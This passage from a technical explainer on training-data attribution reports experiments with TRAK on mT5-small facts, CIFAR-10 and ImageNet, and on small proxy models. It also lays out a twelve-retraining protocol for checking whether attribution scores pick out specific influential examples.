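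A second experiment traced facts in mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on encyclopedia abstracts and selected facts that it got right only after this training. Annotators had labelled the abstracts that stated each fact. When the task was to rank these abstracts above 300 distractors, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25, a word-matching search method.

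Then they removed abstracts and fine-tuned again, using 50 facts and averaging over eight models:

| Abstracts removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Best matches by BM25 | 10% |
| All labelled sources | 12% |

The model still got most of the facts right after every abstract known to state them was removed from its training data. Park and colleagues suggest that some abstracts that state a fact may not be labelled as doing so, that the model may combine facts (the largest pyramid is in Giza, and Giza is in Egypt), or that it may learn from the form of a sentence. For example, a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

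The result is good evidence that TRAK found texts that affected the model's answers, but weaker evidence that their effect was specific to the facts tested. Some abstracts may have taught the model how to fill in blanks in general, and removing those would lower its accuracy on any fact. Measuring accuracy on other facts after the same removal would separate the two explanations. Fifty facts are also a small sample, and a model may depend on fine-tuning data differently from how it depends on pretraining data.

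### How many examples hold up a prediction

Removing training examples can also show how brittle a prediction is, meaning how few removals it takes to make the retrained model get it wrong. The test starts with the target's highest-scoring examples. If a model retrained without 50 of them misclassifies the target, 50 removals are enough. If it still classifies the target correctly, removing a different 50 might have worked, so the test can prove that a prediction is brittle but not that it is robust.

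On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 models was about as good as datamodels fitted on 50,000 models at finding sets of training examples whose removal changes a prediction. This is evidence that the top of TRAK's ranking is useful when only a small part of the full dataset is removed, which the LDS test doesn't directly check because it uses half-size subsets. TRAK's simplified scores have the wrong scale for calculating how many examples must be removed, so in practice someone needs to retrain at several removal sizes to find out.

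Park and colleagues also replaced datamodels with TRAK in ModelDiff, a method for finding how two ways of training lead to different models. The TRAK version used about a hundredth of the computation and reproduced an earlier finding that training on randomly cropped and flipped images made a classifier rely on spider webs to recognize spiders.

### Testing on a smaller model

Retraining takes far less computing if a small model can stand in for a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Datasets that led to lower losses in a small model generally did so in the largest one too. This held even for models trained with 175 times less computing than the largest, including on tasks where they answered no better than chance. At 370 times less, the agreement weakened for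 SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering benchmarks. Agreement on individual examples was also much less consistent for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings.

Each of these correlations was calculated from only ten datasets, some of which came from entirely different sources. Two models can produce the same ranking of sources even if they rank individual documents differently.

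The image experiments come closer to testing attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from small ResNets and used them to predict the losses of the largest ones after retraining. On ImageNet, the largest model's own scores reached an LDS of 0.21, and scores from networks 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the scores deteriorated badly only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller. Since even the largest model's own scores predicted the losses weakly, a more accurate method might lose more accuracy when its scores come from a smaller model.

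Data selection was more sensitive to the size of the smaller model. Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores from smaller models to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. The benefit began to shrink once the smaller model used about a quarter of the larger model's compute, but the selected data still beat random data at every size they tried.

### A test with twelve retrainings

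An LDS from twelve random subsets has a standard error of about 0.3 for each target, which is too much to be useful. Removing the top of the ranking produces a larger effect. Suppose that 100 training examples each raise a target's margin by 0.02 and no others matter. Between random half-size subsets, the margin then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1, while removing all 100 examples lowers it by 2. Twelve retrainings are enough for a controlled test of this kind:

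1. Before looking at any scores, choose about 50 related targets, such as questions on one topic, and 50 unrelated ones.
2. Add up each training example's scores over the related targets, without thresholding. Take the highest-scoring 1% of the training set.
3. Prepare four training sets. One lacks these examples. The second lacks an equal number picked by a simple method, such as nearest neighbours or BM25. The third lacks an equal number of random examples with similar classes or lengths, and the fourth lacks the lowest-scoring examples.
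4. Train three models on each set, using the same three seeds and the same recipe throughout.
5. Compare the average output on each group of targets.

Removing the top-scoring examples should lower the related targets' outputs more than removing examples chosen by the simple method or at random. It should affect the unrelated targets much less. If both groups fall equally, the top-scoring examples are generally useful data. If the simple method works as well, using gradients has no benefit for this purpose. Removing the lowest-scoring examples should raise the related targets' outputs. If it lowers them, the negative scores are unreliable or have the wrong sign.

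The differences need to be larger than the noise between seeds. If the average output of the related targets has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, the difference between two sets of three models has a standard error of about 0.08. A gap of 0.3 would then be convincing, but a gap of 0.1 could easily be noise.

If only four retrainings are possible, the best use is to train two seeds without the top-scoring examples and two without the matched random set. If the model is too large to retrain even once, the same comparison can cover a short stretch of further training from a saved checkpoint, with scores computed for that stretch. If the question concerns the whole run, the alternative is to train a smaller model from scratch, which suits questions about kinds of data better than questions about single documents.
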